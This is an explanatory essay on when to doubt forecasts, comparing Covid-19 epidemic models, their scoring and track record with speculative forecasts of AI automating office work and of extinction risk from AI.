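# When to doubt forecasts of transformative technology: a comparison with epidemiological prediction

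## What is being compared, and what doubt means

Epidemiological forecasters try to predict how many people an infectious disease will infect, put in hospital or kill in the coming weeks. Technology forecasters try to predict what new machines will be able to do, by when, and how they will affect people. The public usually receives both kinds of forecast as a number or a date from an expert, but the basis for that figure can vary greatly between forecasts.

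At the end of August 2021, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) forecast that weekly Covid-19 deaths in the state of Georgia would rise by almost half in three weeks, from 427 in the week ending 4 September to 623 in the week ending 25 September. PropertyCasualty360's *The 10 states facing the worst CDC COVID-19 mortality forecasts* (2021) lists both numbers with those for every other state. They come from an *ensemble*, a forecast that combines the forecasts of many separate models.

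In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, told the Financial Times that "within the next 12 to 18 months" AI would fully automate most of the tasks that lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff do at a computer (quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*).

Some people think the public should take both kinds of claim equally seriously, because they think insiders can again see a major change coming before everyone else. *Something's Coming*, by the screenwriter John August (2025), quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who compared the state of AI to that of Covid in late February 2020. Others disagree, because the Georgia figure came from models whose earlier figures anyone could check against death counts, and there is no comparable record for forecasts that office work will be automated.

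### The terms

A *forecast*, in the strict sense, is a statement of what will happen, with a probability or a range, that can be scored against later events. The CDC still publishes weekly Covid forecasts, but it stopped forecasting deaths in March 2023 (CDC 2026, archive of old forecasts). It now forecasts hospital admissions, which are more frequent than deaths and which hospitals can prepare for by adding staff or postponing elective surgery (CDC, *Behind the Model*). In mid-October 2026, CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) put new admissions for the week ending 24 October at about 3,600, with a range of 2,500 to 5,800.

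That range is a *prediction interval*, which should contain the outcome a stated share of the time. The CDC's share is 95%, so about 19 in 20 such intervals should contain the number that hospitals eventually report. The Georgia figure had intervals too, because CDC (2021) drew 50% and 95% bands on its state charts, but a newspaper table that gives only "623" leaves them out. Prediction intervals can be wide. In January 2021, near the worst of the pandemic, CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2021) gave a range of 16,200 to 29,600 new deaths for a week about four weeks away.

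Suleyman's statement gives a deadline but little else that could be used to score it. The deadline falls between February and August 2027, according to Mynavi News' *Microsoft AI部門のCEO、AIによる雇用への影響は全体の約5%と投稿* (2026), but he gave no probability, and "most" and "fully automated" can be read in different ways. In June 2026 he explained that he had meant tasks, not jobs, and that AI would let people get through their work faster. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, took this as a retreat. Either way, two careful readers could look at the same offices in August 2027 and disagree about whether he had been right.

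A *scenario projection* is a statement of what would happen if certain assumptions held, without a claim that they will. In its *2026 COVID-19 Summer Outlook* (2026), CDC warned of larger increases in hospital admissions, particularly if a variant with moderate ability to escape immunity became predominant. A quiet summer without such a variant would not count against that warning. In practice, forecasts and projections are harder to separate. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collected the CDC's forecasts, asked modelling teams for predictions that allowed for every possible change in policy and behaviour. Most models instead assumed a particular course for both. "If computing power keeps growing as it has, AI will do most office tasks by 2027" would be a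 projection, but Suleyman's quoted sentence contains no such condition.

The *forecast horizon* is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. It is just under four weeks for the Georgia forecast and 12 to 18 months for Suleyman's. The CDC limits its short-term forecasts to one to four weeks ahead and reports that all its models tend to be more accurate for the near future than for later weeks.

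A *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to the present one to base a probability on, and the *base rate* is how often the outcome occurred in that set. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) explain the idea with car insurance in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer might use drivers who live in the same city as its reference class. If 40 in every 1,000 of them had an accident last year, the base rate is 4%. The insurer can then narrow the class by age or type of car, which will change the rate.

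No rule determines which reference class is right. Narayanan and Kapoor borrow an example from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. A Greek exit from the euro had no precedent in 2015, but a forecaster could have classed it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Suleyman's claim could likewise be classed with the spread of earlier office software, the past deadlines of technology executives or the recent progress of AI on written tests, and we have no reason to expect these classes to give similar base rates.

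A forecaster is well *calibrated* if stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. In its August 2021 charts, the CDC put two asterisks beside each state where the ensemble forecast gave a probability of 0.75 or more that weekly deaths would rise over the next four weeks. If the ensemble was well calibrated, deaths should have risen in at least three quarters of the marked cases over many weeks of forecasts. A fall in deaths in one marked state would be only weak evidence of poor calibration.

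A *baseline model* is a deliberately simple forecast that a serious one should beat, such as "next week will be like this week". The United States had 7,327 Covid deaths in the seven days to 1 September 2021. A baseline would have predicted the same weekly number for late September, whereas the ensemble predicted 11,445. If a modeller's forecasts are no better than the baseline over many weeks, they add nothing to it. For Suleyman's claim, the baseline would be that AI automates about as much office work in August 2027 as it does now. Mynavi News cites a Google study of present use that put full automation of tasks below 10%.

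### Three things people call doubt

Someone who doubts Suleyman's claim may believe it is false, suspend judgment, or give it less weight than he does. These positions need different support.

Believing the claim false amounts to making a forecast of one's own, namely that in August 2027 people will still be doing most of this work. That takes evidence about offices and machines. The economist Daron Acemoglu offers some, in an estimate that Suleyman himself passed on to his followers in October 2026. As Mynavi News summarises it, about 20% of the work in the US economy consists of fairly simple office and cognitive tasks that AI could automate, and firms will actually automate about a quarter of that within ten years. A quarter of 20% is 5%. If Acemoglu is right, and if "automated" means that firms have really handed the work over, Suleyman is wrong by a wide margin. (If Suleyman only meant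 what the technology *could* do, the two are closer to compatible, as Mynavi News points out.)

But Acemoglu's 5% is also a forecast. It dates from about two years before Suleyman shared it, and it depends on a guess about how fast firms will adopt a technology that has changed since. A sceptic who relies on it has to defend it, and the same goes for evidence of small effects so far. *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) cites a 2025 report of marginal productivity gains among lawyers and accountants, and a study in which software developers took 20% longer on their tasks with AI than without. Those findings are about the tools people had at the time, so they are weak grounds for confidence about the tools of 2027.

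Suspending judgement only requires showing that the available evidence does not settle the question, for example because the wording is ambiguous or because nobody has a tested model of how better AI leads to finished office work. Neither problem is a reason to expect the claim to fail. Suspending judgement also differs from saying 50%, which is a forecast. A person who says 50% should be willing to take either side of an even bet, and her forecast can be scored against the outcome. If she suspends judgement instead, she has no probability to offer, or only a range too wide to bet on.

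To give the claim less weight, a reader needs a reason to think its author is overconfident, and preferably one that indicates by how much. Suleyman gave no probability, but suppose he had put 90% on his claim, and that executives who made similar claims with 90% confidence had been right six times in ten. A reader with nothing else to go on should then move to about 60%, which still makes the claim more likely true than false. Motives can also justify giving a claim less weight. Suleyman runs a business that sells AI, and August notes that Patel was building a media venture about it. But a motive does not show how much less weight to give, and it is not evidence about what offices will look like in 2027.

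People arguing about AI often slip from one of these positions to another. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, and they add that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader commenting under their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, they can't be confident about what would raise it. The objection is logically fair. Unreliable estimates are a reason to suspend judgement, but the claim that restrictions would increase the risk needs its own argument, which Narayanan and Kapoor promised for a later essay.

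### Three ways to justify a probability

A sceptic who hears a probability can ask where it came from. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster has basically three ways to answer, each of which works only if the forecaster and the sceptic already share some assumptions about the world.

A forecaster can argue from past cases, as a car insurer does, which Narayanan and Kapoor call inductive estimation. She can also argue deductively, from theory. They illustrate this with a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two thirds. Holmes has worked out that the man is hunting for a jewel inside one of six plaster busts, so he can calculate the odds by counting. Or she can give a subjective probability, her own judgement, without showing how she reached it. A sceptic can then judge the forecast only by her track record.

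The Georgia forecast could draw on all three. Some models in such an ensemble are statistical and extend trends in past data. Others rely on theory and simulate how infection passes between people. A sceptic could also check the record of earlier forecasts. Cramer and colleagues had 556,050 predictions from 28 models to evaluate, covering 79 weeks and 55 locations. Suleyman, in Angelo's account of the interview, pointed to the exponential growth of computing power. That is a kind of appeal to past cases, but the step from more computing power to a finished audit or legal brief is his own judgement.

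Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three justifications fail for estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction when governments base policy on those estimates. They mean estimates like those from a months-long forecasting tournament that began in 2022, in which the median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38%. Their standard is strict because a government that limits people's freedom owes those people reasons they could not reasonably reject. They do not object to such forecasts as academic work, or to companies using them.

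They also accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as scores on a benchmark (a standard test of AI systems) or effects on the economy. Such events are neither unique nor rare, so a forecaster who has predicted several of them well has given some evidence that she will predict the next one. Suleyman's claim concerns an economic effect, which is a kind of forecast they accept, so their case against extinction estimates does not automatically apply to it.

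Narayanan and Kapoor do warn about vague or hollow definitions of milestones. When they wrote, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would reach parity with human intelligence before 2040. They agreed with the number because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, but for the same reason they thought the forecast gave policymakers very little information.

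### A difference of degree

Narayanan and Kapoor say that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. They put the coin toss at one end, where past experience is a highly reliable guide. Car accidents come next, since an estimate might shift by 20% with the choice of data. Political events, such as a country leaving a currency, are further along, and human extinction is much further still.

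Some epidemic forecasts are made under difficult conditions. The Forecast Hub opened only in April 2020, and late that month Cramer and colleagues found just four models of Covid deaths to consider, compared with an average of 41 a week in 2021. They write that a new pathogen is hard to predict because early data are irregular, people change their behaviour as an outbreak grows, and a forecast can itself change what people do. Modellers in 2020 could build on earlier work on influenza, Ebola and dengue, so the problem was partly familiar even though the virus was new. The CDC still cautions that its ensembles may miss rapid changes in trend.

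Some technology forecasts have ample data. Engineers have tracked the price of solar panels and the number of transistors on a chip for decades, and a forecast of next year's panel price may well have firmer support than a forecast of a new virus's death toll in its first month. Suleyman's claim lacks such support because it is a *speculative technology forecast*, meaning a forecast about a technology or effect that does not yet exist, made without a tested model or a body of closely similar cases. Most forecasts of *transformative AI*, meaning AI that would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, are also speculative in this sense.

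## How epidemiological models produce a prediction

When a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan at the end of 2019, epidemiologists had no past outbreaks of it to learn from, but they had a model of how an infection passes through a population. Kermack and McKendrick introduced its simplest version in 1927, according to *Survey on mathematical modeling of infectious disease dynamics*, and others have since applied it to measles, influenza and Covid. The large simulations that governments consulted in 2020 build on the same idea.

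### The susceptible-infected-recovered model

A modeller starts by dividing the population into three groups. Susceptible people can still catch the disease, infected people have it and can pass it on, and recovered people have had it and are immune. S, I and R stand for the share of the population in each group, so they always add up to 1. People move only from susceptible to infected to recovered.

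Two rates control how fast people become infected and recover. The transmission rate, β, is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. The recovery rate, γ, is the share of infected people who recover each day. If people stay infectious for seven days on average, γ is 1/7.

Once only a share S of the population is susceptible, an infected person infects βS people a day instead of β. All the infected people together therefore cause βSI new infections a day, while γI of them recover. This gives three equations, here in the notation of *Quantifying indirect and direct vaccination effects arising in the SIR model*:

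dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

The left-hand sides are the daily changes in each group. The *basic reproduction number*, R0, is the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. R0 is unrelated to the R for recovered people. Someone who infects β people a day for 1/γ days infects β/γ people, so R0 = β/γ. An infection spreads at first if R0 is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

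The equations simplify a lot by assuming that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, that nobody loses immunity, and that nobody stays home in response to bad news about the epidemic.

### A worked example

Suppose that R0 is 2.5, that people are infectious for seven days, and that ten infected people arrive in a city of 10 million. Then γ is 1/7, or 0.143, and β is 2.5/7, or 0.357. At first almost everyone is susceptible, so S is close to 1 and the second equation becomes dI/dt = (β − γ)I. The number of infected people therefore grows exponentially at a rate of 0.214 a day, doubling every 3.2 days (ln 2 / 0.214).

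Growth slows as susceptible people become scarcer. The outbreak starts to decline once each infected person infects exactly one other, at R0 × S = 1. With an R0 of 2.5, this happens when 40% of the city is still susceptible and the other 60% has already caught the disease. In general, the turning point comes when a share 1 − 1/R0 of the population is no longer susceptible. Epidemiologists call this share the herd immunity threshold.

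The epidemic continues past the threshold because about 23% of the city is infected at that moment, and these people still infect others, though fewer than one each on average. We can find where it ends by dividing the first equation by the third, which gives dS/dR = −R0 × S, whose solution is S = e^(−R0 × R). At the end nobody is infected, so S = 1 − R, and the final share of recovered people must satisfy 1 − R = e^(−R0 × R). For an R0 of 2.5, that share is 89%.

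Now repeat the calculation with an R0 of 2.0 and everything else unchanged.

| | R0 = 2.5 | R0 = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Early doubling time | 3.2 days | 4.9 days |
| People infected on day 30 | about 6,200 | about 730 |
| All infections up to day 30 | about 10,300 | about 1,400 |
| Share no longer susceptible when growth turns | 60% | 50% |
| Share infected at the peak | 23% | 15% |
| Share infected by the end | 89% | 80% |

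Lowering R0 by a fifth cuts the number of people infected on day 30 by a factor of 8.5, and the total infected by then by a factor of about 7. But it lowers the share of the population eventually infected by only nine percentage points. A modeller who is slightly wrong about R0 can therefore be badly wrong about next month and still roughly right about the whole epidemic, provided nobody does anything to stop it. In practice, forecasters limit the short-term error by starting again from each week's new counts, so that it has less time to grow.

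### Where the numbers come from

The early growth rate is the easiest of these quantities to measure, since it takes only a series of case counts, but it doesn't determine R0. A doubling time of 3.2 days is equally consistent with an R0 of 1.9 if people are infectious for four days, 2.5 if they are infectious for seven, and 3.1 if they are infectious for ten. These three epidemics look alike in their first weeks, but they end with 75%, 89% and 95% of the population infected, respectively.

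Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, used simulated outbreaks to work out what a modeller can learn from infection counts and when. A modeller could estimate the growth rate early and, by the time of the peak, the peak's height and date fairly well. R0 and the final size often remained uncertain even then. More testing before the peak barely improved the estimates, even when it raised the number of observations from 10 to 40.

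Modellers have to estimate R0 using information from outside the case counts. Contact tracers ask who infected whom and when. Within weeks, researchers can use the answers to estimate the *generation interval*, the time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. Blood surveys test a sample of people for antibodies to show how many have already had the disease, including those who never saw a doctor. These surveys come later because they can only detect past infections. Until both are available, modellers use values from earlier outbreaks of related diseases.

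Even a good estimate of R0 applies only to a particular time and place. Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019) stress in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* that R0 is not a biological constant of the pathogen, because it also depends on how people live and on the model used to estimate it.

### Models without a mechanism

A forecaster can avoid most of these difficulties by leaving out the mechanism and extending the pattern in past data. *Empirical Model of Spring 2020 Decrease in Daily Confirmed COVID-19 Cases* fits a simple exponential curve to the decline in King County, Washington. Its main result is the half-life, the time daily cases take to fall by half, which can be calculated from case counts alone. Estimating a reproduction number would also have required the infectious period, which nobody knew well.

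Some statistical models can draw on long records. *Weighted ensemble learning outperforms statistical, machine-learning, and deep-learning models for varicella forecasting* compares 12 models of chickenpox in the Chinese city of Nanjing using 11 years of surveillance data, with the last 24 months reserved for testing. In January 2020, by contrast, a COVID-19 forecaster had only a few weeks of unreliable counts.

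Extending a curve also gives no warning of where it will bend. In the example with an R0 of 2.5, pure exponential growth would produce more infected people than the city has inhabitants by day 65. The susceptible-infected-recovered curve turns well before that because the equations include the dwindling supply of susceptible people. (Someone extending a curve of AI progress has to ask what might play that part.)

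A purely statistical model also cannot predict the effect of a new policy. If no school has closed during the outbreak, the past counts don't show what closing schools would do. In a mechanistic model, β depends partly on how often people meet, so a modeller can remove school contacts and rerun the model. The result is only as good as the estimate of those contacts, but a government can at least compare its options.

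### January and February 2020

Estimates of R0 appeared very quickly. *Reconciling early-outbreak estimates of the basic reproductive number and its uncertainty* (Park, Bolker and colleagues, 2020) collected seven that different teams had posted online between 23 and 26 January, most of them based on much the same Chinese case reports. The lowest central estimate was 2.2, with a range of 1.4 to 3.8. It was formally published on 30 January in *Pattern of early human-to-human transmission of Wuhan 2019 novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV)* (Riou and Althaus, 2020), which compared the virus to SARS and pandemic influenza. The highest was 5.47, with a range of 4.16 to 7.10, although the same team got 3.30 when it assumed that the reporting of cases had doubled in a few days.

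Many of the ranges were too narrow. One team estimated the reproduction number at 3.8 (3.6 to 4.0) and within days revised this to 3.11 (2.39 to 4.13). The new estimate lies outside the old range. Two other papers used Chinese cases up to 22 and 24 January. *Estimation of the Transmission Risk of the 2019-nCoV* puts the number at 6.47 (5.71 to 7.23), and *Estimating the Unreported Number of Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) Cases in China* puts it at 2.56 (2.49 to 2.63). These two ranges don't overlap, so at least one of them must be wrong.

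Park and colleagues traced much of the false confidence to the generation interval. R0 depends on the growth rate, the average interval and how much the interval varies from one infection to the next, and all seven teams had fixed that variation at a single value. With a growth rate of 0.17 a day and an average interval of 8.5 days, which are close to the averages Park and colleagues found, R0 is about 4.2 if every interval is the same length and about 2.4 if the intervals vary as much as they do in the simple model above. After allowing for all three sources of uncertainty, Park and colleagues estimated R0 at 3.0, with a range of 2.1 to 4.6.

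That is a wide range, but all seven of the original ranges lay entirely above 1, so the teams agreed that the virus could spread, even though they disagreed about how fast. In the simple model, even the lowest value in any of the ranges, 1.4, would lead to about half the population catching the virus if nobody reacted.

They knew less about how deadly it was. By 17 February mainland China had reported 72,436 confirmed cases and 1,868 deaths, according to *Phase-adjusted estimation of the number of Coronavirus Disease 2019 cases in Wuhan*. That is 2.6 deaths per 100 cases. Ten days later the totals in *Risk estimation and prediction of the transmission of coronavirus disease-2019 (COVID-19)* were 78,824 and 2,788, or 3.5 per 100. Neither ratio is the risk of dying after infection, because some patients in the count would still die, which made the ratio too low, and most infected people were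 missing from the count, which made it too high. Read, Bridgen and colleagues (2021), in *Novel coronavirus 2019-nCoV (COVID-19)*, estimated that the authorities in Wuhan had detected only about 5% of infections in January.

In February 2020, an outbreak on the Diamond Princess cruise ship gave modellers a closed group in which to estimate the risk of death from infection. In mid-March, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) used an infection fatality ratio for Britain that was derived from Chinese cases. The ratio was 0.9%, with a range of 0.4% to 1.4%.

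In late February 2020, someone worried about Covid could point to a measured growth rate, several independent calculations of R0 and thousands of recorded deaths. British ministers had much of this evidence. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* calls February "a lost month", although all four UK governments knew of a reasonable worst-case scenario in which up to 80% of people would catch the virus.

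Epidemiology rests on many observed outbreaks of similar diseases. Epidemiologists had watched other respiratory viruses pass from person to person many times, and they could use SARS and MERS to fill gaps in what they knew about the new virus, such as its generation interval. The reference class was the process of person-to-person transmission, and the spread of the new virus plainly belonged to it.

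British modellers adapted some of their first Covid models from influenza models and then had to change them a great deal. Children do much of the spreading in seasonal influenza because adults have more immunity. In March 2020, Ferguson and colleagues had to assume that children passed on the new virus as much as adults did, and their results for school closures depended on that assumption.

### Report 9 and the 510,000 deaths

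Report 9, by Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London, came out on 16 March 2020, a week before Britain's first lockdown. It used a simulation they had built for pandemic influenza and modified for Covid. The simulation follows individual people, who meet others at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. Some of its inputs were measurements, some were values for influenza and some were judgements.

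| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 2.4 (they also tried 2.0 to 2.6) | Early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan |
| Infection fatality ratio | 0.9% (0.4% to 1.4%) | Chinese cases, adjusted for age |
| Hospital patients who need critical care | 30% | Early reports from the UK, China and Italy |
| Critical care patients who die | 50% | Opinion of clinicians |
| Contacts in schools | Double those elsewhere | Infection of children in past influenza pandemics |
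| Households that comply with quarantine | 50% | Assumption |

In the simulation, if neither the government nor the public reacted, 81% of the population was infected and about 510,000 people died in Great Britain. The simple model gives 88% for the same R0. Part of the gap probably arises because people in the simulation repeatedly meet the same family members and colleagues. Ferguson and colleagues introduce this case as unlikely, and they say elsewhere that people would very probably change their behaviour even without orders.

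The figure of 510,000 deaths is therefore a scenario projection, one of many in Report 9. The report projected about 250,000 deaths if the government isolated the sick, quarantined their households and kept older people apart. If the government also reduced contacts across the whole population whenever intensive care units began to fill, the projected toll over two years ranged from 5,600 to 120,000, depending on R0, the exact measures and how early they began.

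Ferguson and colleagues attached no probabilities to these scenarios. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, explain that a set of scenarios can become a forecast only if it covers the important uncertainties and someone estimates how likely each scenario is. Anyone who quotes 510,000 deaths as Imperial College's forecast for Britain is in effect treating the do-nothing scenario as certain.

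The paper's wording made that mistake easy. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that in an unmitigated epidemic they "would predict" this number of deaths, and they used "predict" for conditional results throughout. When a newspaper or a minister drops the condition, the result looks exactly like a forecast. According to *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, Marc Baguelin, who co-wrote the Ferguson paper, later told a workshop that people often lump scenarios, projections and worst cases together as forecasts.

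*Chapter 5*, the modelling chapter of an official British report on the pandemic (2023), also reports that early requests to the government's modelling group tended to be for predictions, and that policymakers often took comfort from a line on a graph. The chapter states that models "do not and cannot predict" what will happen. That seems too strong, since the CDC publishes predictions from models every week and anyone can check them against what happened, but it is right about scenarios that run for months and depend on decisions nobody has made yet.

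The confusion has outlasted the pandemic. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* quotes the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's finding that ministers had failed to grasp the difference between forecasts and scenario modelling. It also reports that critics accuse the Inquiry of a similar error for relying on a scenario exercise when it said that locking down a week earlier could have saved 23,000 lives. The Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports* page notes that the head of Britain's statistics regulator wrote to the Inquiry in February 2026 about its presentation of modelling.

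Because Britain intervened, its actual death toll neither refutes nor confirms the projection of what would have happened if it had done nothing. A sceptic has to examine the inputs instead, and some affect the projected toll much more than others. Raising R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 increases the toll only from 410,000 to 550,000. Uncertainty about the fatality ratio matters much more, since deaths rise in proportion to it. A ratio of 0.4% would imply roughly 230,000 deaths, and 1.4% nearly 800,000. The policy conclusion was more robust than the projected toll, as Ferguson and colleagues found that the ranking of the measures hardly changed over most of the fatality range they considered, from 0.25% to 1.0%.

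### Forecasts that change what they predict

The two runs of the worked example differ only in R0, and people could move the city from one to the other by changing their behaviour. If everyone gave up one contact in five, each infected person would infect 2.0 others instead of 2.5. If forecasters announced 6,200 infected people for day 30 and the city immediately cut its contacts by this much, about 730 people would have the disease that day. The forecast would look more than eight times too high, even though the model was correct and the warning had reduced infections.

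Cramer and colleagues call this a feedback loop. It can also work in the other direction, if a reassuring forecast encourages people to go out more. A forecaster could in principle include the public's reaction, but that requires a model of how people respond to news. Only seven of the 28 models that Cramer and colleagues evaluated explicitly assumed that social distancing and similar behaviour would change.

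Feedback matters less over short horizons. Ferguson and colleagues expected a new measure to take two to three weeks to affect hospital numbers, because many of the next patients would already be infected. The public's response to a forecast can therefore do little to change next week's admissions, but it can change admissions over the next three months.

Feedback also gives forecasters an excuse, because whenever a forecast turns out too high, they can claim that the warning worked. In an epidemic, other people can check this claim against contact surveys and movement data, which show whether and when people began meeting less. If people carried on as before, the warning had no such effect and the forecast was wrong.

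Past outbreaks offered the least guidance on how people would behave over a long period. Cities closed schools and bars in 1918, and infections rebounded when they reopened. But Ferguson and colleagues recommended restrictions that might have to continue, on and off, for 18 months or more until a vaccine arrived. They wrote that nobody had attempted anything so disruptive for so long, and that they could not be at all certain it would succeed.

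## How accurate epidemic forecasts have been

From April 2020, modelling teams sent weekly Covid forecasts to the US Forecast Hub, which archived them before the outcomes were known. Teams could correct coding errors after the deadline but could not rewrite forecasts that had turned out badly. Researchers have compared millions of these forecasts with the deaths and cases later reported.

### Scoring a range

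If a forecaster predicts 50 deaths and 45 people die, the forecast is off by five. A prediction interval is harder to score, because a forecaster can be right just by giving a very wide one, such as zero to a million deaths. A useful score therefore has to penalise wide intervals as well as misses.

The *interval score* adds these two penalties together. Take an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, so that α is 0.5 for a 50% interval and 0.05 for a 95% interval. The score is

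(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval)

and lower is better. Cramer and colleagues give the example of a 50% interval from 40 to 60, followed by an outcome of 30. The width costs 20 points. The outcome lies 10 below the interval and 2/α is 4, so the miss costs another 40, for a total of 60. A 95% interval that missed by the same distance would cost 400 points plus its width, because someone who claims 95% should rarely miss.

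Teams forecasting deaths gave the Hub a median and 11 intervals of different widths. The *weighted interval score* combines these into one number. It is half the absolute error of the median plus the sum of α/2 times each interval's score, all divided by the number of intervals plus one half. With these weights, the score of a single-number forecast equals its absolute error, so the score is in units of deaths.

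Suppose three forecasters all expect about 50 deaths, and that two of them give a 50% and a 95% interval.

| Forecast | 50% interval | 95% interval | Score if 51 people die | Score if 30 people die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40 to 60 | 20 to 80 | 2.8 | 10.6 |
| Confident | 48 to 52 | 45 to 55 | 0.7 | 17.7 |
| Single number | none | none | 1.0 | 20.0 |

The confident forecaster does best if 51 people die, but she scores badly if only 30 do. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the cautious forecaster has the best average score, 6.7, compared with 9.2 and 10.5 for the other two. The weighted interval score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster expects her best score when she reports what she believes. She therefore has no reason to make her interval narrower or wider than her beliefs justify.

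Scores rise with the number of deaths, so evaluators divide each model's score by that of a baseline model. The Hub's baseline used the last week's count as its median forecast for every coming week and based its intervals on past week-to-week changes in the count. A ratio of 0.8 means 20% less error than this baseline. Evaluators also adjust the ratio for teams that skipped some weeks or states, since those may have been harder to forecast.

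### Deaths in the United States

Cramer and colleagues scored forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths one to four weeks ahead, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. Across the 50 states, the ensemble forecast had 39% less error than the baseline. Its 95% intervals contained only 90% of the outcomes, so it was slightly overconfident about extremes, but its 50% intervals were well calibrated and contained 53%.

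Individual models were much less reliable. Of the 27 models that the evaluation compared with the baseline, nine did no better than it. The worst had more than three times the baseline's error. Three models gave 95% intervals that contained only about a third of the outcomes.

The ensemble made the single best forecast less often than any other model, but it was the only one that ranked in the top half more than three quarters of the time. It was also the only one that beat the baseline in every location, with error reductions ranging from about 10% in Vermont to about 60% in New York. This consistency matters to health officials because they can't know which model will do well next month.

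The type of model made little difference to accuracy. The best performers included models that simulate transmission and models that mostly extend past trends, and some did well without data on people's movements or other extra inputs. Teams didn't need to simulate transmission to forecast next week's deaths well, though doing so may be essential for comparing policies.

Two features of the evaluation probably make the field look better than it was. Cramer and colleagues included only models that had submitted forecasts in at least 60% of the weeks. These 28 were a minority: *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* reports that more than 100 models submitted forecasts of cases, hospital admissions or deaths to the Hub. The evaluation also begins too late to capture the first rise in deaths in many states, so it doesn't show how well these teams would have done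 in March 2020, when governments were making some of their largest decisions.

Averages over 79 weeks also obscure how the models performed in the weeks that mattered most. The models tended to predict too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when they were falling. In some fast waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. In Louisiana and Michigan they contained it at least 95% of the time, but only because they were very wide.

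The CDC's forecast of 623 weekly deaths in Georgia during the Delta wave came from this ensemble. A reader who knew the ensemble's record would have planned for more than 623 if she expected deaths to keep rising, and for fewer if she expected them to start falling soon, but she couldn't have used the record to predict which would happen.

### Cases in the United States

Forecasts of new cases were much less accurate than forecasts of deaths, though they could have been more useful, because people test positive well before they die. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts for the country, its states and its counties, made between July 2020 and December 2021. Only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline at state level, and 11 at national level.

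Most teams were far too confident. No team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of the outcomes at any geographic level, and one team's 95% intervals contained as few as 23%. The baseline always predicted no change, yet it beat many teams during rises and falls because its prediction intervals were wider.

The forecasts performed worst when cases were growing. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of observed case counts fell within the 95% prediction intervals. Forecasters were also late in predicting the epidemic's direction. They predicted an increase most often for weeks in which cases were peaking.

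The CDC checked these forecasts as it published them. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the ensemble's 95% intervals for states and territories contained fewer than half of the outcomes even one week ahead. After similar failures in later surges, the CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. Its last set, at the start of the Omicron wave, had the worst scores of the period, and in most places reported cases fell outside the 95% interval at every forecast horizon.

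The paper's abstract says that "most" case forecasts outperformed the baseline, whereas its discussion says that few teams did. The discussion is the better summary, since 15 of 22 teams failed to outperform the baseline at state level.

Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, reached a similar result by a cruder method. They measured the percentage error between each model's central forecast and the cases reported four weeks later, ignoring the intervals. About two thirds of the models did worse than assuming no change, and about one third did worse than extending the recent trend in a straight line. This suggests that, over four weeks, it was usually safer to assume cases would stay level than to assume the recent trend would continue.

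The two evaluations differ on ensembles. Lopez and colleagues found that the Hub's ensemble was among the best forecasts and beat the baseline at every geographic level, but Chharia and colleagues found no type of model superior, ensembles included. The different measures may explain part of the disagreement. Percentage error can't exceed 100% for forecasts that are too low but has no upper limit for forecasts that are too high, so a few very large overestimates can dominate an average. Chharia and colleagues also grouped the Hub's ensemble with several teams' own combinations of models, and some of those combinations may have been poor.

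One team beat the Hub's ensemble on most measures. Its model, LNQ-ens1, combined three machine-learning models, whose weights the team adjusted by hand each week based on their recent performance. The combined model's 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes at every geographic level. But the team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves, so nobody knows whether its method would have stayed accurate in the months that were hardest to forecast.

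### Europe

The European Covid-19 Forecast Hub ran a similar exercise for 32 countries. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) evaluated its first year, from March 2021 to March 2022. Individual models had a typical ratio of 1.04, slightly worse than the baseline, while the ensemble had a ratio of 0.71.

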